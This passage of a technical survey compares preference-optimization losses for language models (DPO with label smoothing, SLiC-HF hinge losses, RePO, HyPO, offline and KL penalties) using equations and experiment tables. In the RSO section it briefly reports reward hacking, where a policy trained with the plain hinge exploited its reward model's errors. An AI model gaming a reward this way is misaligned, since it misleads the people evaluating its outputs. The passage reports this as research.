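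### Label smoothing

DPO can have a finite target without switching to a squared loss. Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO, and Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives its loss as

−(1 − ε)·log σ(βρ) − ε·log σ(−βρ).

The slope of the label-smoothed logistic loss with respect to ρ is β·(σ(βρ) − (1 − ε)), which is zero at βρ = log((1 − ε)/ε). At β = 0.1, a pair labelled once has a target margin of 22 with ε = 0.1 and 46 with ε = 0.01. Beyond the target the loss rises again, so label smoothing adds a pull back towards the reference. This pull is weaker than IPO's because the slope of the smoothed loss never exceeds βε, while the slope of IPO's squared loss keeps growing.

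In the bandit with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss has its minimum at probabilities of about 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. These are further from uniform than IPO's result but no longer deterministic. Setting ε to about 0.27 would give a single pair the same target as IPO.

Smoothing also reduces the targets of pairs whose labels already disagree. For p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the effective preference probability is 0.74, and the target margin at β = 0.1 falls from 13.9 to 10.5. If the labels record the raters' choices accurately, the smoothed loss underestimates how strongly they prefer the winner. A single label doesn't show the strength of that preference, so cDPO and IPO each give all pairs labelled once the same target.

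### Training that stops early

An unbounded target matters less if training never gets near it. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit DPO's overfitting, and practical runs last a few passes over the data. The margin a run reaches then depends on the target and on how fast the policy moves, and β affects both.

Kruzhilov models this with a stopping tolerance, here written δ. Training on a pair effectively ends when the slope of the loss with respect to ρ falls below δ, which stands for the combined effect of gradient noise, learning-rate decay and a limited number of steps. For DPO the slope has size β·σ(−βρ), so training stops at

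ρ = (1/β)·log(β/δ − 1), for β > 2δ.

At the reference policy, the slope is β/2. If β is below 2δ, this slope is already under the tolerance, and the model predicts that the policy never moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases past 2δ, the predicted margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6δ and then falls. The usual reading of β, that a smaller value lets the policy move further, is therefore correct only when β is above the peak value.

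Kruzhilov tested the prediction by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The table shows some of the results on held-out pairs.

| β | Mean margin | β × mean margin | KL from the reference, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28.1 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
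| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 0.01 |

The third column rises by a factor of several hundred, but it would be constant if every run had reached a finite target set by the preferences. The mean margin peaks near β = 0.0025. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.3 reduces the mean margin by a factor of 6, whereas the target margin would fall by a factor of 30.

The data have the predicted shape, but the model predicts the size of the margins only roughly. Kruzhilov estimated δ at about 0.0006 from the same runs and had to scale the predicted curve down to roughly a third to match the mean margins. Two runs in the table reached margins of 16 and 28 even though they lie inside the dead zone, where the model predicts no movement in the policy.

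Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which cancels most of the effect of β on training speed. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2. In his AdamW runs on another dataset, the policy stayed near the reference when β was 0.000001 or less but learned clearly when β was 0.001. The dead zone is therefore unlikely to affect ordinary DPO training.

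Dividing the DPO loss by β also removes that effect, and the stopping margin then becomes (1/β)·log((1 − δ)/δ). This is the label-smoothing target with δ in place of ε. Early stopping thus gives DPO a finite margin that shrinks as β grows, much as an explicit target would, so the claim that β has no influence on unanimous pairs does not hold when training stops early. But δ depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the same β lets the model move further from the reference model in a longer run. In one of Kruzhilov's experiments, with β = 0.01 and plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token rose from 0.48 after one pass over the data to 0.81 after six.

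The DPO loss is a poor measure of this movement because it depends on β and ρ only through their product. A second run in the same experiment doubled β and halved the learning rate. After six passes, the two runs had almost identical validation losses (0.521 and 0.522), but the second run's KL divergence was 0.28, about a third of the first's.

IPO is also sensitive to training speed, which depends on how the code scales the loss. If the loss is written as (βρ − 1)², its slope at the reference policy is −2β, so a small β slows training under plain gradient descent, as it does in DPO. Azar and colleagues multiply their squared loss by τ, which makes the initial slope −1 for every τ. Kruzhilov lists a version without that factor, whose initial slope gets steeper as the coefficient shrinks. All three versions have the same minimum, but a run that stops early can end at a different margin under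 each.

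## Sequence likelihood calibration: the hinge loss and its supervised term

The hinge loss in the tables above is one of two terms in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). It compares two responses by their probabilities under the trained policy alone. The other term is supervised and raises the probability of a chosen target text. Because neither term contains log-ratios against a reference policy, the only parts of the loss that can keep the policy near its starting point are the supervised term and the flat part of the hinge.

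### Calibration before human preferences

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, developed SLiC for summarization and similar tasks, without using human preferences. Supervised fine-tuning usually shows a model one correct output per input, so the model learns to make that output probable but is not trained to compare plausible alternatives. As a result, searching more widely for the most probable output can produce a worse one.

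Sequence likelihood calibration added a training stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generated 15 candidates for each training input, and a similarity score compared each one with the human-written target. Further training then made the more similar candidates more probable. The method was offline because all the candidates were generated before this training began.

Zhao and colleagues compared four calibration losses. The rank loss takes a better candidate y_w and a worse one y_l and applies a hinge with a constant margin δ:

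max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)).

The margin loss makes δ proportional to the candidates' difference in similarity, and the list-wise loss makes δ proportional to their difference in rank. The expected reward loss has no hinge, and minimizing it raises the candidates' average similarity, weighted by their probabilities.

They also tried two regularization losses. One was cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the human-written target. The alternative was a KL divergence between the current and fine-tuned models' next-token predictions, measured at each token of the target text. This KL term differs from the one in RLHF, which averages over responses that the policy generates.

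The table gives the ROUGE gain over the fine-tuned model for a 500-million-parameter model on four summarization datasets. ROUGE counts word overlap with the human-written summary. Training settings differed between the two groups of rows.

| Varied component | Variant | Average gain in ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | Rank | 4.27% |
| | Margin | 3.63% |
| | List-wise rank | 3.49% |
| | Expected reward | 3.47% |
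| Regularization | None | 3.48% |
| | Cross-entropy | 4.06% |
| | KL divergence | 4.09% |

About 85% of the gain remained without regularization. The KL and unregularized runs have identical scores on one of the four datasets, which may be a copying error. ROUGE is also a poor test of regularization, because both the calibration loss and the supervised term train the model to resemble the human-written summary. The results don't show whether the unregularized model got worse in other ways.

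### The SLiC-HF loss and its gradient

A year later, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the rank loss but let human preferences decide which response is better. With cross-entropy as the regularizer, the loss for one example is

L = max(0, δ − [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]) − λ·log π(y_t),

where y_t is the target text and λ sets the weight of the supervised term. (The paper writes y_ref for the target, but that text need not come from the reference policy.)

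Let Δ = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) be the absolute margin, and let Δ_ref be the same difference under the reference policy. The margin ρ in DPO and IPO is Δ − Δ_ref. SLiC-HF uses Δ, so its loss does not require a reference model.

The gradient depends on which side of δ the absolute margin lies:

- If Δ < δ, the gradient is −∇log π(y_w) + ∇log π(y_l) − λ·∇log π(y_t).
- If Δ > δ, the gradient is −λ·∇log π(y_t).

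When Δ is below δ, a gradient step raises the log-probabilities of the preferred response and the target and lowers that of the rejected response. The hinge loss has the same gradient with respect to Δ whether Δ is 0.1 or 100 below δ, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

When the margin exceeds δ, the hinge term is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The update is then an ordinary fine-tuning step on the target text, or no update if λ = 0.

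This saturation limits how far the loss pushes a pair apart but does not shrink a margin that has grown too large. If other updates lower Δ below δ, the hinge pushes again at full strength. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the hinge stops pushing once the preferred response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

### What the supervised term anchors to

Zhao and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy term keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, while saving the memory for a second copy of that model. The comparison holds only in part. Let D be the distribution of target texts for a prompt. The average of the supervised term, leaving out λ, is

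E_{y∼D}[−log π(y)] = H(D) + KL(D‖π).

The entropy H(D) does not depend on the policy, so minimizing this term pulls π towards D. The term does not include the reference policy. The fine-tuned model is near D only to the extent that it learned those texts.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, y_w, y_l and a separate target y_t, and the policy can set each probability freely. With δ = 1, the SLiC-HF loss approaches its lowest value as the probability of y_t approaches 1, provided y_w remains at least 2.7 times as likely as y_l. This is true for every positive λ and every reference policy. A policy trained with a KL penalty and finite rewards would instead give all three responses some probability, in proportions that depend on π_ref.

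A real network stays far from that extreme, which would require memorizing the target for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues started from the checkpoint that best predicted held-out targets. Near such a checkpoint, the supervised term penalizes changes that make typical target texts less probable, so it acts somewhat like a KL penalty. But further training on the same targets can also move the policy away from the checkpoint as it fits those texts more closely.

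Cross-entropy also differs from the KL penalty in that it depends only on the probabilities of the target texts, while the KL penalty rises when the policy generates text that is unlikely under the reference. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a nonsensical response that never occurs in D and has a reference probability of e^(−100), and scales everything else down by a tenth. Each target's log-probability falls by 0.105, so cross-entropy rises by 0.105 however absurd the new response is. If the policy previously matched π_ref, KL(π‖π_ref) rises from zero to about 9.7.

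The choice of target therefore determines what the term preserves. Zhao and colleagues tested human-written summaries and the best of eight summaries sampled from the fine-tuned model as targets. A summary's probability of being selected as the best of eight is at most eight times its probability under the model, so the sampled targets stay fairly close to what the model already produces. They also remove the need for human-written text.

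Human-written and sampled targets performed about equally in practice. When a ranking model labelled the pairs, human-written targets led to an 86.2% win rate and sampled targets to 85.5%. When a reward model labelled them, the win rates were 82.4% with human-written targets and 83.5% with sampled targets.

A third option is to use the preferred response itself as the target. The supervised term then keeps raising log π(y_w) after the hinge has saturated, so the margin can continue to grow. Some later papers present this version as SLiC-HF, although the original allows the target to be a different text. Some modified versions of DPO also include supervised terms of this kind, with separate theoretical analyses.

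### How SLiC-HF performed

The SLiC-HF experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. It has 117,000 posts with human-written summaries for fine-tuning and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries from various models. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 policy in two ways. The direct variant used the human comparisons as they were. The sample-and-rank variant sampled eight summaries per post from the fine-tuned model and used an 11-billion-parameter model, trained on the human comparisons, to choose the winners.

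| Training | Words per summary | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | 38.0 | 86.2% |

These win rates come from the same ranking model that labelled the training pairs, so the last row probably overstates the improvement. But SLiC-HF also did best in a human evaluation on 100 posts, where crowd workers chose its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, compared with 13% for the human-written summary and 5% for each of the two fine-tuned models.

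The word counts suggest that the supervised term only weakly held the models to their targets. Human-written summaries average 27 words, yet SLiC-HF models that used them as targets wrote 38 to 41 words. In the direct variant, summaries kept getting longer while the calibration loss fell, without leveling off. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on summaries from other models caused this, and they stopped at the checkpoint that the ranking model scored highest. They do not report λ, and a larger value might have kept the summaries shorter.

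Human raters also compared SLiC-HF's summaries with published summaries from another team's 6-billion-parameter model, which was trained with PPO. They preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 66% of the time when the ranking model had labelled its training pairs, and 56% of the time when a reward model had, though the second result was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer (37 to 38 words against 33), and its advantage mostly disappeared among summaries of similar length. Its practical benefit was clearer, since it keeps one model in memory during training, while PPO keeps four of similar size.

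### Two losses called the hinge

Tang and colleagues list SLiC as the hinge member of the GPO family, but their hinge acts on the reference-relative margin ρ. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, treat the two versions as separate losses. In the notation used here, the plain hinge and the reference-normalized hinge are

max(0, 1 − βΔ) and max(0, 1 − βρ).

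The plain hinge is SLiC's comparison term with δ = 1/β, multiplied by β. Liu and colleagues describe the normalized hinge as the support vector machine counterpart of DPO, after the classification method that popularized the hinge loss. A "hinge" or "SLiC" option in software could be either version, and checking whether the code subtracts the reference log-probabilities shows which one it is.

The two losses require different amounts of movement from the reference policy. Under the normalized hinge, every pair starts at ρ = 0 and stops at ρ = 1/β. Under the plain hinge, a pair stops at ρ = δ − Δ_ref, which varies from pair to pair. With δ = 1, a pair that the reference already ranks correctly by a margin of 5 needs no movement, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by 30 has to move by 31. The target margins given earlier for the hinge therefore apply only to the normalized version.

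If the reference gives every response the same probability, Δ_ref is zero for every pair and the two hinges coincide. Tang and colleagues' theorem then implies that minimizing the plain hinge corresponds to a KL-regularized objective whose reference is uniform over all possible responses. This penalty favours spreading probability evenly over every possible string, most of which are gibberish. It does not keep the policy near the fine-tuned model, so SLiC-HF needs a separate term to do that.

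### A satisfied margin with the wrong ranking

A weakness of the reference-relative margin is that a pair can satisfy it while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction and illustrate it with a pair for which Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1.

The reference policy makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. Training has reduced that factor to 2.7, so the order is still wrong, but ρ is already 2. The table compares four losses on the pair at this point, with β = 1 and δ = 1.

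| Loss | Value | Effect of the next step on the margin | Where the upward push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.13 | Raises it, with 12% of the maximum weight | Never |
| Normalized hinge | 0 | None | Δ = −2 |
| Squared (IPO) | 1 | Lowers it | Δ = −2 |
| Plain hinge (SLiC) | 2 | Raises it, at full strength | Δ = 1 |

Yuan and colleagues discuss DPO, whose gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. The normalized hinge stops pushing a pair apart while the rejected response is still 7.4 times as likely as the preferred one. IPO also pulls the pair back to that point if it moves past it.

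However, the example depends heavily on β. At DPO's default β of 0.1, the logistic loss keeps 45% of its maximum weight on the same pair, and the normalized hinge and IPO continue to Δ = 7. A smaller β shifts the problem to pairs that the reference misranks by a larger margin, which are easy to find among long responses. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of about −50.

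Wrong rankings are common even with good references. Yuan and colleagues measured Δ_ref on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for three references based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One of them had already been trained on preferences with a method that uses no reference policy, and it still ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly. Since total log-probability favours short responses, some of these errors probably reflect length more than quality. A policy also generates text token by token rather than choosing between two finished responses, so ranking one pair wrongly doesn't mean it usually writes bad answers.

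Their remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref) in the DPO loss. The loss then uses the absolute margin on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly and is unchanged on the rest. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks.

The change also weakens the link with the KL-regularized objective. Suppose raters split evenly between two responses and the reference margin of A over B is −3. DPO's loss is smallest when the policy keeps that margin, because the raters have given no reason to change it. HyPO's loss is smallest at −1.5, halfway between the reference margin and equal probabilities, because it drops the reference margin for labels that favour A and keeps it for labels that favour B.

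Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, approach the same problem through theory. They define an undesirable solution space, the set of policies with Δ_ref < Δ < 0, which have improved on the reference but still rank the pair wrongly. The KL-regularized optimum itself ranks the preferred response higher only if

Δ_ref > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β.

If the reference favours the rejected response by more than the scaled reward gap, the optimal policy favours it too. This happened in the earlier two-response example where the reference favoured B, because Δ_ref was −2.2, below the threshold of −1.386.

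Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize fundamentally different objectives whenever the condition fails. The DPO derivation needs only the equation between reward gaps and margins, which is true whichever response π* ranks higher. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the rejected response in these cases, as the best trade-off between reward and KL. The wrong ranking comes from the objective that the two methods share, and avoiding it requires a policy further from the reference.

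Their argument about training is stronger. The gradient on a pair weakens as the policy improves on the reference, so a short run may leave the pair in the undesirable region. DPO moves the pair out slowly, whereas under the normalized hinge a pair can stay there permanently. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints to the RLHF objective so that a pair's target can't be a negative absolute margin.

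### RSO's comparison of the hinges

Liu and colleagues tested the logistic loss and both hinges on the same model and data. Their main proposal, RSO, concerns which responses to compare in the training data. They argue that because the goal is to estimate the optimal policy π*, these responses should come from π* rather than from the fine-tuned model or an unknown mixture of models.

Sampling directly from π* is impossible, so the algorithm approximates it with rejection sampling. The fine-tuned model generates 64 responses, and a reward model scores them. The algorithm accepts each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among those not yet accepted, and repeats until it has eight. It keeps almost only the top-scoring responses when β is small and accepts everything when β is very large. The experiments used β = 0.5 for sampling. The losses used a separate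 coefficient of 0.05, so the hinges reached zero at a margin of 20, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF.

They combined the three losses with three sources of pairs, again starting from a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The table gives the percentage of outputs that PaLM 2-L, a larger language model, preferred to the human-written summary on TL;DR or to the dataset's preferred reply on a set of assistant dialogues.

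| Task and source of pairs | Logistic (DPO) | Plain hinge | Normalized hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, human comparisons | 67.7 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| TL;DR, fine-tuned model's samples | 69.0 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| TL;DR, rejection sampling | 71.9 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 24.0 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Dialogue, fine-tuned model's samples | 39.6 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 41.0 | 32.6 | 38.6 |

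Adding the reference improved the hinge in all six rows, by 1 to 7 points. This is fairly direct evidence that the reference in the margin helps, since nothing else in the loss changed. The logistic loss scored 0.6 to 3.6 points higher than the normalized hinge, but when Liu and colleagues applied models trained on TL;DR preferences to news articles, the normalized hinge did better with two of the three sources of pairs. Human raters also showed no clear preference between the two losses.

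The source of the pairs often mattered more than the loss. On dialogue, switching from human comparisons to rejection sampling raised the score with the logistic loss by 17 points, while the largest gap between losses in any row was 9 points.

On TL;DR, the plain hinge had the highest win rates according to the reward model that guided training, but PaLM 2-L ranked it last. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited the reward model's errors. A second reward model also ranked the plain hinge first, but it was trained on the same human comparisons and may have shared those errors.

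These runs left out SLiC's supervised term, so neither a reference nor a target text constrained the plain hinge loss. In a separate test on TL;DR, Liu and colleagues restored the term with weights from 0 to 500.

| Weight of the supervised term | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to PaLM 2-L (%) | 67.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.4 |

They concluded that the term brings no significant gain. The flat result is odd, because a weight of 500 should make training resemble plain fine-tuning. Perhaps the policy can improve its summaries without making the target texts less likely, or the code scales the terms in a way that reduces the effective weight. Liu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model win rate in each run, which may have hidden differences that appeared later in training.

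### RePO and the return of the plain hinge

The plain hinge reappeared in Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*. The name refers to the ReLU function, max(0, x), which is the hinge in neural network terminology. RePO divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response before comparing them:

M = log π(y_w)/|y_w| − log π(y_l)/|y_l|, with loss max(0, γ − M).

The loss has no reference policy or supervised term, and γ is its only setting. Averaging per token removes the bias towards short responses. It also changes the scale of the margin, so γ = 0.4 corresponds to an absolute margin of 80 for two 200-token responses.

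RePO simplifies SimPO, a 2024 method that applies the logistic loss log(1 + e^(β(γ − M))) to the same quantity. This loss divided by β approaches the RePO loss as β grows. Wu and colleagues state the limit for the gradient but don't divide by β, and without that division the gradient would grow without bound. The omission matters little in practice because the Adam optimizer largely cancels constant factors. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and ended up close to RePO.

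Wu and colleagues present saturation as a way of filtering data. With γ = 0.4, the share of pairs with a zero gradient rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of a 467-step run, so about half the pairs contributed to the later updates. A larger γ keeps more pairs active and raises the average margin. As γ increases, benchmark scores first improve and then decline, and they attribute the decline to overfitting.

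They also argue that minimizing max(0, −x) minimizes the 0-1 loss, because on a bounded interval it is proportional to the largest convex function that never exceeds the 0-1 loss. This inference fails when raters disagree. With γ = 0, the kink is at zero, which violates Bartlett and colleagues' condition for a convex loss. If 80% of raters prefer A, the average loss is smallest at M = 0, so the policy learns no preference between the responses. A positive γ, which people would use in practice, moves the kink away from zero and restores the condition, so that version is sound for a different reason than the one they give.

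The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following that adjusts for the length of the answers.

| Starting model | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 26.9 | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, pairs ranked by a better reward model | 33.9 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 65.1 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

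SLiC-HF and RePO both use a plain hinge, yet RePO scores 6 to 24 points higher, so the shape of the loss cannot explain SLiC-HF's weak results. The two methods differ in length normalization and in the supervised term, which Wu and colleagues apply to the preferred response in their version of SLiC-HF, but the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

Wu and colleagues also applied the hinge to DPO's reference-relative margin. This raised DPO's score from 48.2 to 50.3 on Llama-3 and from 70.4 to 73.8 on Gemma-2. In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the logistic loss had scored slightly higher than the hinge. Another variant, RePO++, keeps the logistic weighting for margins below γ and sets the gradient to zero above it. It scored higher than the simple hinge in some settings and lower in others.

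RePO has no reference model, so it offers no direct way to measure how far the policy has moved. Wu and colleagues propose using the average of M during training as a substitute for KL divergence, because it tracked the rise and fall in benchmark scores. This average can indicate that training has gone on too long, but it does not measure distance. Like the offline penalty, it stays the same when a change affects both responses in a pair equally.

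## The offline penalty compared with the KL divergence

The KL penalty in RLHF and the offline penalty from the expansion around the reference policy both summarize the log-ratio, but they use different summaries over different responses. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio. The KL penalty is the mean of ℓ under the current policy, while the offline penalty is the mean of ½ρ² over pairs in the data, where ρ is the difference between the two responses' values of ℓ. If the responses y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from μ, then

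E_μ[½ρ²] = ½·E_μ[(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))²] = Var_μ(ℓ),

because half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is its variance. Tang and colleagues state this only for pairs from the current policy, but it is true for every μ.

Suppose again that a prompt has two responses, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each probability 0.5. Training has moved the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the log-ratios are 0.470 and −0.916, and the KL divergence is 0.193. The offline penalty for this policy depends on μ. It is 0.48 if μ produces A and B equally often, 0.31 if μ matches the current policy, and only 0.019 if μ produces A 99% of the time.

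When μ equals π_ref and the policy moves only slightly from π_ref, the penalty is about twice the KL divergence. At probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, for example, the penalty is 0.0101 and the KL divergence is 0.0050.

The variance formula assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, but real datasets often pair outputs from two different models. The penalty is then the average of the log-ratio's variances under the two models, plus half the squared difference between its means.

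### The gradient identity

Training follows gradients, and the gradients of the two penalties are closer than their values. The KL divergence depends on the policy through the log-ratio and also through the sampling of responses, so its gradient has two terms:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ℓ(y)·∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇log π(y)].

The second term is zero because probabilities always sum to one.

For the offline penalty, μ does not change with the policy, and the gradient is

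∇E_μ[½ρ²] = E_μ[(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))·(∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂))].

Multiplying out gives two terms that each involve one response, such as ℓ(y₁)·∇log π(y₁), and two cross terms, such as ℓ(y₁)·∇log π(y₂). Independence lets the expectation of a cross term split into a product, E_μ[ℓ(y₁)]·E_μ[∇log π(y₂)]. If the pairs come from the current policy, the second factor is zero and the cross terms disappear. The remaining two terms have the same expectation, so the gradient is

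2·E_π[ℓ(y)·∇log π(y)] = 2·∇KL(π‖π_ref).

Tang and colleagues give this identity without the factor of 2 because their derivation halves the gradient of ½ρ² one time too many. The missing factor doesn't change the gradient's direction, but it matters when converting β into the weight of a KL penalty.

The identity also requires the code to treat the sampled responses as fixed when it differentiates. In the example, the derivative with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.222 for the KL divergence and 0.444 for the penalty on the policy's own samples. Differentiating the penalty through the sampling as well gives 0.259. This last derivative becomes negative once A's probability exceeds about 0.92, because a nearly deterministic policy almost always produces the same response and its log-ratio hardly varies. Minimizing the penalty this way would then push the policy towards always answering A,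 which has the highest KL divergence possible in this example.

An earlier form of the result comes from variational inference, which fits a simple distribution q to a posterior p that is known only up to a constant. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) define the log-variance loss as half the variance of log(q/p) under some distribution r. They prove that its gradient equals that of KL(q‖p) if r is set equal to q after differentiating, and warn that setting it before does not work. The unknown constant drops out because adding a constant to log(q/p) does not change its variance, much as Z cancelled in the DPO derivation. They trace the resulting gradient estimator to Salimans and Knowles (2014) and Kool and colleagues (2019).

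Richter and colleagues note that the log-variance loss is a true divergence, zero only when q equals p, if the support of r includes the supports of both q and p. A preference dataset almost never covers both supports.

When the pairs are drawn from any other μ, the cross terms generally remain, and the penalty's gradient is twice the covariance between ℓ and ∇log π under μ. The KL gradient is the same covariance under π. The offline penalty therefore weights each response by its fixed frequency in the data, whereas the KL penalty weights it by its probability under the current policy, which changes during training.

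### Squared log-ratios as estimates of KL

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning have studied a one-response version of the penalty, ½ℓ(y)², as an estimate of the KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares it with two other common estimates. The table gives the results for responses sampled from the current policy.

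| Estimate from one response | Expected value | Expected gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | KL(π‖π_ref) | Zero |
| ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1 | KL(π‖π_ref) | Gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) |
| ½ℓ² | Generally not KL(π‖π_ref) | Gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) |

The first two estimates have the right value but the wrong gradient, because differentiating them ignores how the policy affects which responses appear. The squared estimate has a biased value, but it is the only one with the intended gradient. Tang and Munos point to several open-source projects that differentiate one of the other two. In their small simulations, differentiating ℓ added only noise, and the KL divergence rose. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports experiments in which training was steady with the squared estimate but had gradient spikes with the second estimate in the table.

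These results assume that the responses are sampled from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the squared estimate's gradient becomes biased when the responses come from an older version of the policy, though generally less than the gradients of the other two estimates. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) analyses a case closer to offline training, in which the responses are sampled from π_ref. The squared estimate's gradient then generally differs from that of either KL divergence, but it matches the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) to first order when π is near π_ref. An offline run whose data come from the reference policy therefore starts with a penalty that acts like KL(π_ref‖π), and the match weakens as the policy moves away from the reference.

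Offline, the one-response estimate also differs from the pairwise penalty. Its average over μ is

E_μ[½ℓ²] = ½·Var_μ(ℓ) + ½·(E_μ[ℓ])².

The last term penalizes changes that affect all responses equally, which leave the pairwise penalty unchanged. For example, halving the probability of every response in the data raises the one-response estimate to 0.24. When the samples come from the current policy, the last term contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so the choice between the pairwise penalty and the one-response estimate matters only off-policy.

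Both versions have to use the log-ratio of the whole response. Many implementations instead compute a KL loss at each token and add up the losses. Tang and Munos show that this gives at best part of the gradient, because it leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

Some recent methods use a variance as the entire training loss. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) samples several responses to each prompt and minimizes the variance of ℓ(y) − r(y)/β. This is the offline penalty when the reward is constant. The variance is zero when ℓ(y) equals r(y)/β up to a constant, as it does under the optimal policy π*. Training on samples from an older policy can therefore lead to the optimal policy if they cover enough responses, even though the gradient during training is not the KL gradient. According to *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with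 a version of this loss.

### A counterexample with mixtures of Gaussians

Tang and colleagues constructed a case in which reducing the offline penalty does not reduce the KL divergence. Each response is a single real number. The reference policy is a mixture of three normal distributions centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 each. The trained policy is the same mixture shifted by a distance c, which is the policy's only parameter. The data distribution μ has three narrower peaks at randomly chosen positions.

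At c = 0, the policy equals the reference and both penalties are zero. Between c = −1 and c = 1, the offline penalty has several local minima, some far from zero. Gradient descent on the penalty can settle in one of these while the KL divergence remains large. Tang and colleagues found their example within five random attempts, so such cases are not rare in this setting.

A simpler choice of μ shows how the extra minima arise. Suppose half the data cluster around 0 and half around 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

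| Shift c | Offline penalty | KL(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | about 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | about 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | about 9.6 |

At a shift of c = 0.8, the policy's left and middle peaks lie on top of the reference's middle and right peaks. Around the data, the two densities differ only by the ratio of the weights, so the penalty is small. The policy's right peak is at 1.6, where the reference has almost no probability and μ has no data. This peak accounts for nearly all of the KL divergence. Descending the penalty from c = 0.7 moves the policy to c = 0.8, further from the reference.

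The example depends on the policy having only one parameter. If every response had its own adjustable logit (its log-probability before normalization), the penalty would be a convex quadratic function of the logits, so every local minimum would be global. A language model has many shared parameters and falls between these two cases. The counterexample proves that the two penalties can behave differently during training, but it doesn't show how often they do so in a language model.

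### Measurements on a summarization model

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with about 700 million parameters on human comparisons of summaries, using several values of β. During training, they recorded the offline penalty and a sample-based estimate of the KL divergence.

With the squared loss and a large β, the penalty stayed low and rose together with the KL divergence. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL divergence. This fits the theory, since the expansion and the conversion between the two penalties are accurate only near the reference policy. Offline training always starts there, so Tang and colleagues are somewhat optimistic about controlling the KL divergence through the penalty.

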